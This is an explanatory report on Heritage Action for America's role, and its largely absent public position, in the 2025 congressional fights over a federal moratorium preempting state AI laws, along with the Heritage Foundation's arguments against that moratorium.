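# Heritage Action for America in the 2025 Fight over State AI Laws

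## What is Heritage Action, and what did Congress try to do to state AI laws in 2025?

Heritage Action for America is a conservative lobbying and grassroots organization in Washington, D.C. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank founded in 1973, set it up in April 2010 to press members of Congress to adopt the Foundation's policies. Heritage Action and the Foundation are legally separate, but they share a president, Kevin Roberts, and press coverage often calls either one "Heritage".

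In 2025, American conservatives split over whether Congress should stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. Republican leaders tried to do so twice, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and in December President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

### A think tank and its lobbying arm

Tax law explains why the Foundation wanted a second organization. The Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but it must limit its lobbying. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Chung, 2025), lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. Most charities follow that standard, but a charity can instead elect a spending test. It then pays a 25%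 tax on lobbying above a ceiling that never exceeds $1 million a year, with a lower ceiling of $250,000 for appeals to the public. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization such as Heritage Action may lobby without limit. It may also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning is not its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts.

Heritage Action says on its website that this status is "what allows us to back specific legislation". That slightly overstates the difference, since a charity can also back a bill if it limits its lobbying, but the practical difference is still large. Nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, so the Foundation can publish at length on a policy question. A campaign that urges thousands of people to call their senators before a vote does count, and Heritage Action can run one without having to stay under a lobbying limit.

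The founders said openly that Heritage Action was meant to pressure legislators. In the founding announcement, carried by The Daily Signal, Edwin Feulner, then the Foundation's president, borrowed Ronald Reagan's line that if you can't make legislators see the light, make them feel the heat, and wrote that Heritage Action "will be the heat". A few days later, in *New Fangs for the Conservative Beast* (2010), Feulner and Michael Needham, Heritage Action's first chief executive, cited the health-care law that Democrats had just passed as a defeat that good analysis alone could not prevent. The Foundation had more than 630,000 members, with over 1,500 supporters in each of 110 congressional districts. Feulner and Needham promised to run television ads in the home district of any wavering congressman and to send well-briefed constituents to the district office. They also promised that Heritage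 Action would stay out of electoral politics.

Heritage Action is mid-sized by Washington standards. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Heritage Action For America* page show revenue of $15.5 million in 2024, down from $20.9 million two years earlier, and expenses of $14.8 million. It had 41 staff in 2024. Roberts received $170,642 from Heritage Action that year and $682,571, about four-fifths of the total, from related organizations. His statements therefore don't automatically represent Heritage Action.

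### Key votes, scores and Sentinels

Heritage Action calls its method an "inside-outside" strategy. Its lobbyists meet lawmakers and their staff in Washington, while its field staff work with local activists, whom it calls Sentinels, to build pressure in a lawmaker's own district. An older count from InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, put the number of Sentinels at nearly 20,000. Heritage Action trains them and sends them materials for each campaign, sometimes with a list of undecided lawmakers, or "target members."

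Before a "key vote," Heritage Action announces how it wants members to vote and that it will count the result in its scorecard, which gives every member of Congress a percentage grade. Its *Key Votes* page lists, for example, a July 2025 call for a "yes" on a House bill against a central bank digital currency. Co-sponsoring a bill can also count. In March 2026, Heritage Action (2026) reported twelve key votes and eight key co-sponsorships for the Congress that began in January 2025. Because that is a short list for fifteen months of legislating, what the organization chooses to score is a fair guide to its priorities.

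Heritage Action's grades matter mainly among Republicans, because a bad grade gives a Republican's next primary challenger a line of attack but does a Democrat no harm. InfluenceWatch reports that in the 2019–2020 Congress, House Republicans averaged 85%, Senate Republicans 73%, and House Democrats 1%.

The 2013 government shutdown showed how powerful these methods could be. Republican leaders wanted to avoid a showdown over the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law, but Heritage Action wanted Congress to refuse to fund it, even at the risk of closing the government. Time's *Hidden Hand* (2013) recounts that Heritage Action ran a nine-city bus tour, spent $550,000 on digital ads aimed at Republican districts, and then announced that it would score a procedural motion that let the law's funding continue. Wavering Republicans quickly sided with the group, and Speaker John Boehner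 dropped the leadership's plan. Two weeks into the shutdown, Heritage Action sent an email attacking a House Republican proposal to end it. WBUR's *Heritage Action* (2013) reported that the email was widely credited with sinking the proposal before a vote.

The health-care law survived, and the campaign caused a good deal of bitterness. Representative Renee Ellmers, a Republican, asked publicly why Heritage Action was spending its money against conservatives rather than against a Democratic senator who had voted for the law. Senator Orrin Hatch, also a Republican, warned that the Foundation could lose "its clout and its power" through this sort of radicalism, Talking Points Memo's *GOP Senator* (2013) reported. Heritage Action's recruits for the bus tour included Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who wrote the Senate's version of the AI moratorium twelve years later.

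Heritage Action's influence in 2013 is a poor guide to its influence in 2025. In an article published while Trump was out of office, the news outlet NOTUS found Republicans who no longer paid much attention to the group's scorecard because Trump's approval had come to matter more. Ryan Walker, then Heritage Action's executive vice president, denied that its influence had waned. But Josh Hawley of Missouri, then the only senator with a perfect score, told NOTUS that a score had never changed his vote. A high score may show only that a senator already agrees with Heritage Action.

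### The moratorium in the House

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law where the two conflict. Congress can also preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, as it did for airline fares and routes in 1978. Frazier and Thierer (2025) classed the AI proposal as express preemption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favored preemption. They counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in state legislatures.

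The House put its version in section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. It would also have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time. The section contained no federal AI rules to replace them.

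The ban's full text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition was broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary software for screening tenants or job applicants. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the moratorium, expected it to block state rules on biased hiring algorithms, deepfakes in political campaigns and automated decisions by health insurers.

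There were exceptions, and their scope is less clear than either side tended to admit. Under one simple exception, which House Republicans added late, states could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this exception mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material.

The other exception had three parts, covering laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, laws that put no substantive requirements on AI beyond those already imposed by federal law or by a general law applying equally to comparable systems, and laws whose fees were reasonable and even-handed. Frazier and Thierer treated these as separate ways to qualify. On that reading, a general ban on deceptive business practices would still apply to an AI company, but a rule requiring impact assessments only from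 companies that use AI would not. However, the text joins the three parts with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them. Few general consumer-protection laws have the promotion of AI as their main purpose, so most of them would have survived only if a court decided that they did not "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer noted that courts often resolve such doubts in favor of the states.

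The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd Rule bars "extraneous" provisions from reconciliation bills, meaning those that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on either is incidental to another aim. Any senator can object to such a provision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, then advises on whether it breaks the rule, and keeping a provision that does takes 60 votes.

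A flat ban on enforcing state laws looks much more like regulation than budgeting, so Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband money. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.5 billion fund that pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the Senate text of 5 June would withhold broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI. The group opposed both versions, but its description matched the one the committee's Republicans gave. On this account, a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money.

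The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagreed, arguing that the 5 June text imposed a ban on every state from the day the bill became law, whether or not the state took any money. The committee then revised the language. Axios (2025) reported in *AI moratorium rebranded "temporary pause"* that by 23 June the parliamentarian had approved a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Sources told Axios that adding $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts had helped the version win approval, because it gave parts of the section a small but measurable effect on the budget.

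How much money a state would risk by regulating AI remained in dispute to the end. The bill added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure, separate from the House's $500 million for federal computer systems. Cruz released another revision in late June and said, according to The Sun (Malaysia), that it restricted only states that drew on the new $500 million. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation had told Axios that the previous version let the administration take back existing BEAD grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. Staff for the committee's Democrats also believed that the entire fund was at stake.

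The amounts of money at risk under those two readings differ by a factor of more than eighty. If Cruz was right, the moratorium would have applied only to states that accepted it, and a large state that valued its AI laws could have turned down its share of $500 million without much difficulty. If the critics were right, a state would have had to choose between its AI laws and its whole rural broadband program. Insurance Journal (2025) described the final Senate version in Cruz's narrower terms. But Axios (2025) listed the risk to internet grants among several Republican senators' reasons for opposing the provision.

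### Five years, then nothing

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of those Republicans. Her state had a law protecting artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI copies, and she had argued since May that Congress should not suspend state protections before it had passed its own. She had also objected that the earlier Senate text undermined state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. In the last days of June, she and Cruz struck a deal. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reports that it would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws.

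The deal collapsed during the "vote-a-rama", the long session in which senators vote on one amendment after another before a reconciliation bill passes. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the provision.

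The margin is weaker evidence of senators' views on preemption than it seems. Tillis cast the only vote against striking the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, senators had little reason to stand by a moratorium that was going to fail. Opposition from the states had grown before the vote. Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the proposal, along with legislators from all 50 states. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee where the provision began, promised to keep working for preemption.

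### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt came in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Trump supported the idea. Congress passes a defense bill every year, which makes it an attractive place to add measures that might not pass alone. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it, so a plain ban did not have to be written as a budget measure. But the defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed support from some Democrats.

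In early December Scalise announced that the bill would not include preemption. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed preemption, MacKenzie described the abandoned measure as a ban on state AI safeguards and credited its defeat to a coalition that included parents, faith leaders, unions and more than 290 state lawmakers.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its main terms. Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge any state law that was more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list the state rules it considered a problem. He also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws, a tactic much like the one Cruz had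 tried in June. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct government lawyers to argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, but a judge decides whether they are right. It can also direct agencies to attach conditions to grants, but only where Congress, which controls federal spending, allows it. It cannot repeal or suspend a state law, which stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state repeals or changes it.

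As of mid-June 2026, ABC News had found no indication that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the order. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The administration had also published a policy framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

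## What did Heritage Action itself do?

Heritage Action endorsed the budget bill on 30 June 2025, while the Senate text still contained the moratorium, and again on 3 July, two days after the Senate removed it. One newsletter listed the group among the moratorium's opponents, but no statement by Heritage Action itself on the moratorium, the defense-bill attempt or Trump's executive order has been found. Its public advocacy was mostly about taxes, Medicaid and energy subsidies.

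### What it told activists in May and June

On 17 May, five days before the House vote, Heritage Action's *Saturday Summary* (2025), a weekly email to activists, covered three disputes over the bill: the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes, Medicaid, and the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Heritage Action called the cap a guardrail against wasteful spending by states such as California and New York. On Medicaid, it favored work requirements and a smaller federal share of the cost for childless adults without disabilities. The email did not mention the moratorium.

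Elsewhere in the same email, Heritage Action asked readers to help the Trump administration end "censorship" by Big Tech by texting "FTC", for the Federal Trade Commission, to a number it provided. It also credited its state advocacy team with 89 new laws in 18 states that year and said another 30 bills were waiting for governors to sign them. Its work in state legislatures gave Heritage Action a practical reason to dislike a federal ban on enforcing state laws, but it didn't make that connection for readers.

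Heritage Action apparently did not announce that it would score the House vote of 22 May, when Republicans approved the budget bill with the moratorium in it, as a key vote. The 21 June edition of its *Saturday Summary* (2025) described a different bill, H.R. 4, as its "first Key Vote of the Congress". That bill, which the House passed in June, cancelled $9.4 billion in funding for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

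Heritage Action later wrote that it had applauded the House bill's "key legislative wins" and urged the Senate to make "critical improvements". The best guide to what it meant is the 21 June email, which compared the House bill with the Senate Finance Committee's text. Heritage Action wrote that the Senate text improved on the House's Medicaid reforms and would make several business tax breaks permanent. AI was not among the points it listed, but that means little by itself, because the Finance Committee deals with taxes and health programs, and the moratorium was in the Commerce Committee's part of the bill.

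In a more telling passage of the email, Heritage Action explained the Byrd Rule without using the moratorium as an example, even though the parliamentarian cleared the moratorium under that rule the same weekend. A group campaigning hard for or against the moratorium would probably have used it. Heritage Action offered a general toolkit on the bill and asked readers to urge their senators to stand with Trump.

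### The claim that it opposed the moratorium

The evidence that Heritage Action opposed the moratorium comes from Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article from late June 2025. The article listed the "advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation" among the moratorium's opponents, along with the House Freedom Caucus and dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general. It did not quote Heritage Action or describe anything the group had done.

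The Foundation did criticize the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes an objection that the proposal would override state efforts against Big Tech without replacing them with federal safeguards, and credits it to the "Heritage Foundation". Obsolete may have mistakenly attributed the Foundation's view to Heritage Action. But its writer specified the "advocacy arm", which suggests they knew there are two organizations, and they may have heard something from Heritage Action's lobbyists. The article therefore doesn't establish that Heritage Action took a position.

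Futurism's *Tune Change*, by contrast, cited Heritage Action's endorsement of the budget bill as part of its argument that the Foundation had pushed for a package containing the moratorium. Heritage Action did endorse the bill, but that is weak evidence of its view of one provision in a very large package. Many Republicans wanted the bill without the moratorium. As Adams (2025) later recalled in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the bill a "huge win" for Americans in June but said that it could not strip states of their right to regulate AI. Heritage Action could have publicly taken the same position while still supporting the bill.

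### The votes it chose to score

Heritage Action endorsed the Senate's bill on 30 June, hours before the Senate struck the moratorium. *Heritage Action Endorses Senate's Big Beautiful Bill* (Adams, 2025) quotes two of the group's leaders. Kevin Roberts said the Senate had "sharpened" the House's work. Steve Chartan, the vice president for government relations, said he was pleased to see many of the group's priorities in the Senate version and wanted Congress to pass "the best package possible" quickly. Neither mentioned AI in the quoted remarks.

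That day Heritage Action also made the Senate's vote on the whole bill a key vote, so a senator who voted against the bill because of the moratorium could expect a lower grade. Senators who only wanted to remove the moratorium faced no such threat, because Heritage Action had announced no key vote on that amendment. Its list of Senate key votes has two entries for 30 June, one for the bill and one for an amendment on Medicaid.

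The Medicaid entry shows that Heritage Action was willing to score a single amendment to this bill. In *KEY VOTE* (2025), the group backed a proposal by Senator Rick Scott of Florida to phase out the 90% federal share of costs for new enrollees in expanded Medicaid after 2030. It could have issued a similar notice about the moratorium. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, told senators that same day that it would score their votes on the amendment to strike the moratorium.

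Technology was also within Heritage Action's usual range. In July 2024 it had designated the Kids Online Safety Act and a companion bill on children's online privacy a key vote, asking senators to vote "yes" on new federal rules for technology companies.

Heritage Action may not have scored the moratorium vote because it cared more about Medicaid, or because it did not want to take sides in a fight among Republicans. Its choice of key votes fits both explanations equally well. It is less likely that Heritage Action expected a vote too lopsided to separate one senator from another, because on 30 June nobody could count on the 99–1 result.

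### The notice of 3 July

After the Senate passed the bill, Heritage Action pressed the House to accept the Senate's version. Roberts said it was time for the House to "do its job", according to Caldwell (2025), in *Heritage Action Labels Big, Beautiful Bill a Key Vote*. The House Majority Whip, who rounds up Republican votes, quoted Heritage Action's statement of support on a page of endorsements.

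Heritage Action's formal notice, *“YES” On The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), is the fullest account of what the group liked and disliked in the final bill. It praises the tax cuts, border wall money, Medicaid work requirements, cuts to green-energy credits and defunding of Planned Parenthood, but does not mention AI.

The moratorium was gone by then, so Heritage Action had no need to mention it when describing the bill. But Heritage Action also went beyond the bill's contents. It commended lawmakers for scaling back the House's more generous deduction for state and local taxes, asked for effective taxes on remittances (the money immigrants send abroad), and urged Congress and the administration to act on priorities that had been left out. If Heritage Action had wanted to welcome the end of the moratorium or ask Congress to try again, this was an obvious place to do it.

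The silence is therefore reasonable evidence that AI was not a public priority for Heritage Action in this bill, but not that the group supported the moratorium or had no opinion on it. Heritage Action might have lobbied against the moratorium in private and then seen no point in embarrassing Ted Cruz, an ally since 2013, after such a heavy defeat. Even a lobbying disclosure that named the moratorium would not show the group's position, because federal law requires organizations to report the issues they lobbied on but not which side they took.

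### New leadership and the defense bill

When the Senate voted, Heritage Action had not yet replaced Ryan Walker, its executive vice president, who left in June 2025; it named his successor on 28 July. Roberts remained president throughout, and both he and Chartan made statements about the bill that week without mentioning AI, so the leadership gap doesn't explain the omission.

The successor was Tiffany Justice. Heritage Action's *Saturday Summary* (2025) introduced her to activists on 2 August as a co-founder of Moms for Liberty, a parents' group with more than 325 chapters. She was in the job when Steve Scalise tried to put preemption in the defense bill and when Trump signed his executive order.

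Heritage Action announced no key vote on the defense bill. Its next House key votes after July 2025 came in January 2026, on subjects such as health insurance subsidies and earmarks. The lack of a key vote on the defense bill is less informative than the lack of one in June, because Scalise dropped preemption before the House could vote on it. Heritage Action could still have campaigned on the issue beforehand, as it had with other bills before they reached the floor.

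On 2 December, while preemption was still under discussion, Adams covered the dispute for The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet that the Foundation founded. Adams gave the case against preemption at some length, citing Texas's AI law and a letter from state attorneys general, but reported no position from Heritage Action. Adams's tone was hostile to the earlier moratorium, but it would be a mistake to attribute that hostility to Heritage Action.

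Adams also asked Sanders's office about the return of preemption. The office replied that Sanders supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration, but did not repeat her June objection. With the White House openly backing preemption, Republicans who had opposed it in the summer had more reason to be careful. Heritage Action, which had spent the year urging activists to support Trump's agenda, may have been careful for the same reason, but that is a guess.

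Justice left in March 2026 to work on voter engagement, according to Heritage Action. In April, the group announced that Chartan would take over as executive vice president. He had spoken for Heritage Action during the budget fight and was by then vice president of government relations at the Foundation, so leaders' job titles don't always show which organization they are speaking for.

### The chip letter of 2026

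Heritage Action took a clear position on AI in August 2026, but on technology exports to China rather than state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China* (2026) reported that it had joined two other policy groups, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, in a letter to House Republican leaders. The groups asked them to include three bills in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten export controls on advanced AI chips, the Chip Security Act would strengthen enforcement against smuggling them to China, and the MATCH Act would improve coordination with allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The groups called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy such technology.

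In the letter, Heritage Action asked Congress, in its own name, to put restrictions on the AI industry into a defense bill. This makes its silence on preemption a year earlier harder to explain by a lack of interest in AI, although its interest may have grown in the meantime. The letter does not indicate which side it would have taken on preemption, because export controls are a federal matter and a group could support all three bills whether it wanted to defend state AI laws or have Congress override them.

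## What did Heritage argue, and how strong was the case?

Policy staff at the Foundation made the detailed case against the moratorium in a series of opinion articles published between June and December 2025. Because Heritage Action exists to promote the Foundation's policies, these articles are the best guide to what it might have argued had it campaigned on the issue, though it is not known to have adopted their arguments.

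Foundation staff were right that the ban would have reached well beyond chatbots, and that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. They overstated the danger to some child safety laws, and their answer to the argument about China was weak.

### States as the first line of defense

Daniel Cochrane, a technology researcher at the Foundation, set out the main objections in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025), which the Foundation published on 9 June after it had run at Fox News. Cochrane argued that Congress had failed to act against Big Tech, so states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had become the first line of defense, with laws on children's safety online, data privacy and censorship by platforms. The moratorium would put many of those laws at risk, "with no federal safeguards to replace them".

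Cochrane also appealed to federalism, arguing that because nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI, states should try different rules and see which ones work. Utah, for example, requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and Arkansas and Montana were working on property rights in AI models and their outputs. Cochrane added that states would need the freedom to respond if AI put many people out of work, but gave few examples of state laws that would help, the closest being Tennessee's ban on cloning musicians' voices.

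The most specific objection was to the phrase "automated decision systems". Cochrane thought the House definition was broad enough to include TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's recommendation engine. If so, the ban could cover laws written for social media, even though most people thought it was about AI.

On 28 June, three days before the Senate vote, Annie Chestnut Tutor, a policy analyst at the Foundation, applied the same reasoning to child safety in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (2025). Tutor counted 38 states that had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and 24 that required adult websites to check visitors' ages. Congress had passed the Cruz-sponsored TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against nonconsensual intimate images, but no comprehensive law on AI and children.

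The U.S. Chamber of Commerce drew the opposite lesson from the same act, taking it as proof that Congress could legislate on AI and would use ten years of "breathing room" to do so (Richards, 2025). One narrow statute is weak evidence for that, and a moratorium with no deadline for federal rules gave Congress little reason to hurry.

### The kind of preemption the Foundation would accept

Cochrane was open to limited preemption. The same article accused California and Colorado of imposing "European-style" rules that hurt small companies and open-source developers, and suggested that Congress consider narrow limits on bills that followed their model. Cochrane disagreed with the moratorium's supporters about how many state laws Congress should override and what it should replace them with.

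The two sides even disliked some of the same laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had proposed a moratorium the year before, singled out Colorado's AI law and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. But Cochrane offered no test for deciding which laws Congress should block. Colorado's law requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, while SB 1047 dealt with the largest, most powerful AI models. It would be hard to write one rule that applied to both but not to Utah's and Tennessee's laws.

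By December, Foundation staff were putting more emphasis on when Congress should preempt state laws. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, wrote that Congress should pass federal standards first and only then preempt the state laws that conflict with them. This condition is stricter than Cochrane's because it rules out even a narrow ban on state laws until Congress has passed standards to replace them.

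*Don’t Let Big Tech Hold America’s Kids Hostage*, a Daily Signal article from 26 November, makes a similar argument, but Toscano and Hayden (2025) wrote it as staff of the Institute for Family Studies, which is separate from the Heritage Foundation. A House committee had just unveiled 19 child safety bills while Republican leaders were trying to put preemption in the defense bill. Toscano and Hayden suspected that the leaders were offering the bills to stop child safety advocates from opposing preemption. They also thought this was a bad trade, because the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act no longer required platforms to design their products with children's wellbeing in mind.

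Toscano and Hayden wanted Congress to take both subjects out of the defense bill and consider them separately. They accepted that "narrow preemption" might be appropriate in a standalone bill on AI standards, a position close to Cochrane's. Cochrane did not make their complaint about bargaining with child safety bills.

### How far the ban would have reached

Cochrane's reading of the definition is natural. The House text, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered systems that issue a "recommendation", and a social media feed recommends videos that people mostly watch. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom PYMNTS quoted, thought the definition would also cover search results and mapping directions.

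But a law was at risk only if it regulated such a system. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, one of Tutor's examples, plainly does, because it requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an addictive algorithmic feed. An age check on an adult website, however, controls who gets in and does not regulate the site's algorithms. The Utah and Texas app-store laws that Tutor cited also control access. They require stores to verify account holders' ages and obtain parental consent for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*. A company could have claimed that such laws regulate automated systems, particularly if it used software to estimate ages, but that claim would have been harder to defend.

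On privacy, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Frazier and Thierer replied that state privacy laws would mostly remain in force because they cover any business that handles personal data, whatever technology it uses, but conceded that provisions aimed specifically at AI could be blocked. Cochrane had claimed only that the ban might block "provisions" of privacy laws, such as limits on using algorithms to predict consumers' behavior. Such provisions are common. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, lists 17 states, including Texas, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling.

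Frazier and Thierer also suggested that, instead of passing a law against AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". However, the House text protected automated decision systems as well as AI. A requirement counted as generally applicable only if it applied in the same way to comparable systems that were neither, so a rule for automated lending systems alone would probably have failed that test.

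A state could still have enforced a ban on lending discrimination that covered both human loan officers and software. Richards, for the Chamber, made the broader point that attorneys general could keep applying consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law to AI as they would to any other tool. The Foundation's fullest answer came in December, in *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* (Hodges 2025). Wesley Hodges, then acting director of its technology policy center, argued that general laws mostly work after someone has been hurt, whereas a safety rule can prevent the injury. A legislature that wants seatbelts in cars has to require them. Hodges added that electrification had needed its own safety codes and utility commissions.

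This is a good answer when a technology creates a danger that older law did not anticipate, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, but it is weaker for old harms, like fraud, that existing law already covers. Hodges also treated general law as almost entirely lawsuits, although states license professions and set safety standards without waiting for an injury.

### A Utah law under two versions of the ban

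Utah's H.B. 238 is a useful test. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) says it expands the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated imagery.

Under the House text, a defendant could have argued that the law restricts what AI systems may produce and so could not be enforced for ten years. That argument would have failed even if a court agreed that the law regulated AI, because the text's exception for criminal penalties would have covered the law.

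The Senate text then dropped the exception for criminal laws. Tutor was writing about that version, so the warning about child abuse imagery was much better founded than it would have been in May. Cruz rejected the warning, saying in remarks carried by The Daily BS (2025) that the bill did not affect laws of general applicability, and that these included Tennessee's voice-cloning law and a Texas law on child pornography.

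The five-year compromise of 29 June named laws on child sexual abuse material and children's online safety as examples of generally applicable laws, which seemed to settle the matter in Utah's favor. But it protected laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that this condition probably applied to every kind of law on the list, a reading that rests partly on the placement of a comma. They expected the compromise to fail to protect the laws it named, and thought any company facing enforcement could sue.

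H.B. 238 would probably have passed even this test. It extends to AI a prohibition that already applied to other images, and a judge would be unlikely to find that unduly burdensome. But Utah might have had to prove this in court, whereas the House text had offered a plain exemption. According to Axios (2025), the burden wording drew immediate objections.

Cochrane had chosen a good example in June with Utah's law on disclosing the use of generative AI, which would have fared worse. The law applies only to AI, so it could not meet the House's requirement of equal treatment, and the state could have enforced it only if a violation carried a criminal penalty. Under the compromise, Utah could have called it a law against deceptive practices, which were also on the list. But the whole burden of the law falls on companies that use AI, so they could easily have argued that it was "disproportionate".

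### Do state laws conflict, or only differ?

Thierer (2025) made the best-developed case for a pause in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, sent to a House committee in April. Thierer argued that a "learning period" would give new products and small companies room to grow, and lawmakers time to learn which problems needed rules. Thierer cited earlier pauses that Congress had imposed, including a 1998 law against discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

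These precedents answer the complaint that Congress should never displace state rules without writing its own. But they are much narrower than the moratorium, as Alvarez pointed out about the internet tax law. Thierer had proposed pausing new AI rules at every level of government, including the federal one. The House text would also have suspended state laws already in force, but it would have left federal agencies free to regulate.

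Supporters of the moratorium said that companies faced a "patchwork" of state laws. Cruz called those laws "disparate and conflicting" in a summary quoted by MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). Two laws conflict in the strict sense when a company cannot obey both. Obsolete asked supporters for an example of state AI laws that conflict. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that backed the moratorium, replied that states had used 57 different definitions of AI. Having so many definitions is a nuisance, but a company can satisfy them all by complying with the widest. Colorado's requirement to keep hiring data does not conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, because California makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep.

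The evidence for conflict is somewhat better in data privacy, where the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites reporting on inconsistent state standards for consent. But complying with different state laws can be expensive even when they don't contradict each other. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting and audit requirements for AI developers. A large company can hire people to handle both, while a startup may struggle.

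Nobody in this debate gave a convincing estimate of what differing state laws would cost. Richards cited a Chamber report in which most small-business owners said they believed that such differences would raise their compliance and litigation costs, but those answers reflect the owners' concerns more than their actual expenses. The number of bills is no better as a measure of cost. The Consumer Federation of America quoted Dean Ball, a White House technology official, as saying that only a few dozen of the 1,000 or more AI bills amounted to substantive regulation.

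Hodges conceded that there were "legitimate concerns" about a patchwork of state laws. That was wise, because the Foundation's staff could accept that compliance costs money and still argue that suspending nearly every AI-specific state law was out of proportion to the problem.

### California and China

Many conservatives worried that California would end up regulating AI for the whole country. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument directly to red states in December. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Sacks said red states' attempts to protect conservatives from bias would have limited effect because California had more market power and more of the industry. He argued that only a federal framework could provide that protection.

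Foundation staff shared the worry and used it against the Senate bill. In *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) pointed out that tying the ban to broadband money would let rich states such as California and New York refuse the money and keep their laws, while small conservative states with large rural populations would feel they had to give theirs up. California's share of the BEAD fund was $1.9 billion, against an annual budget of about $327 billion. New York's was $664.6 million, against about $254 billion. According to Obsolete's figures, Montana was due roughly as much as New York, but the sum equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

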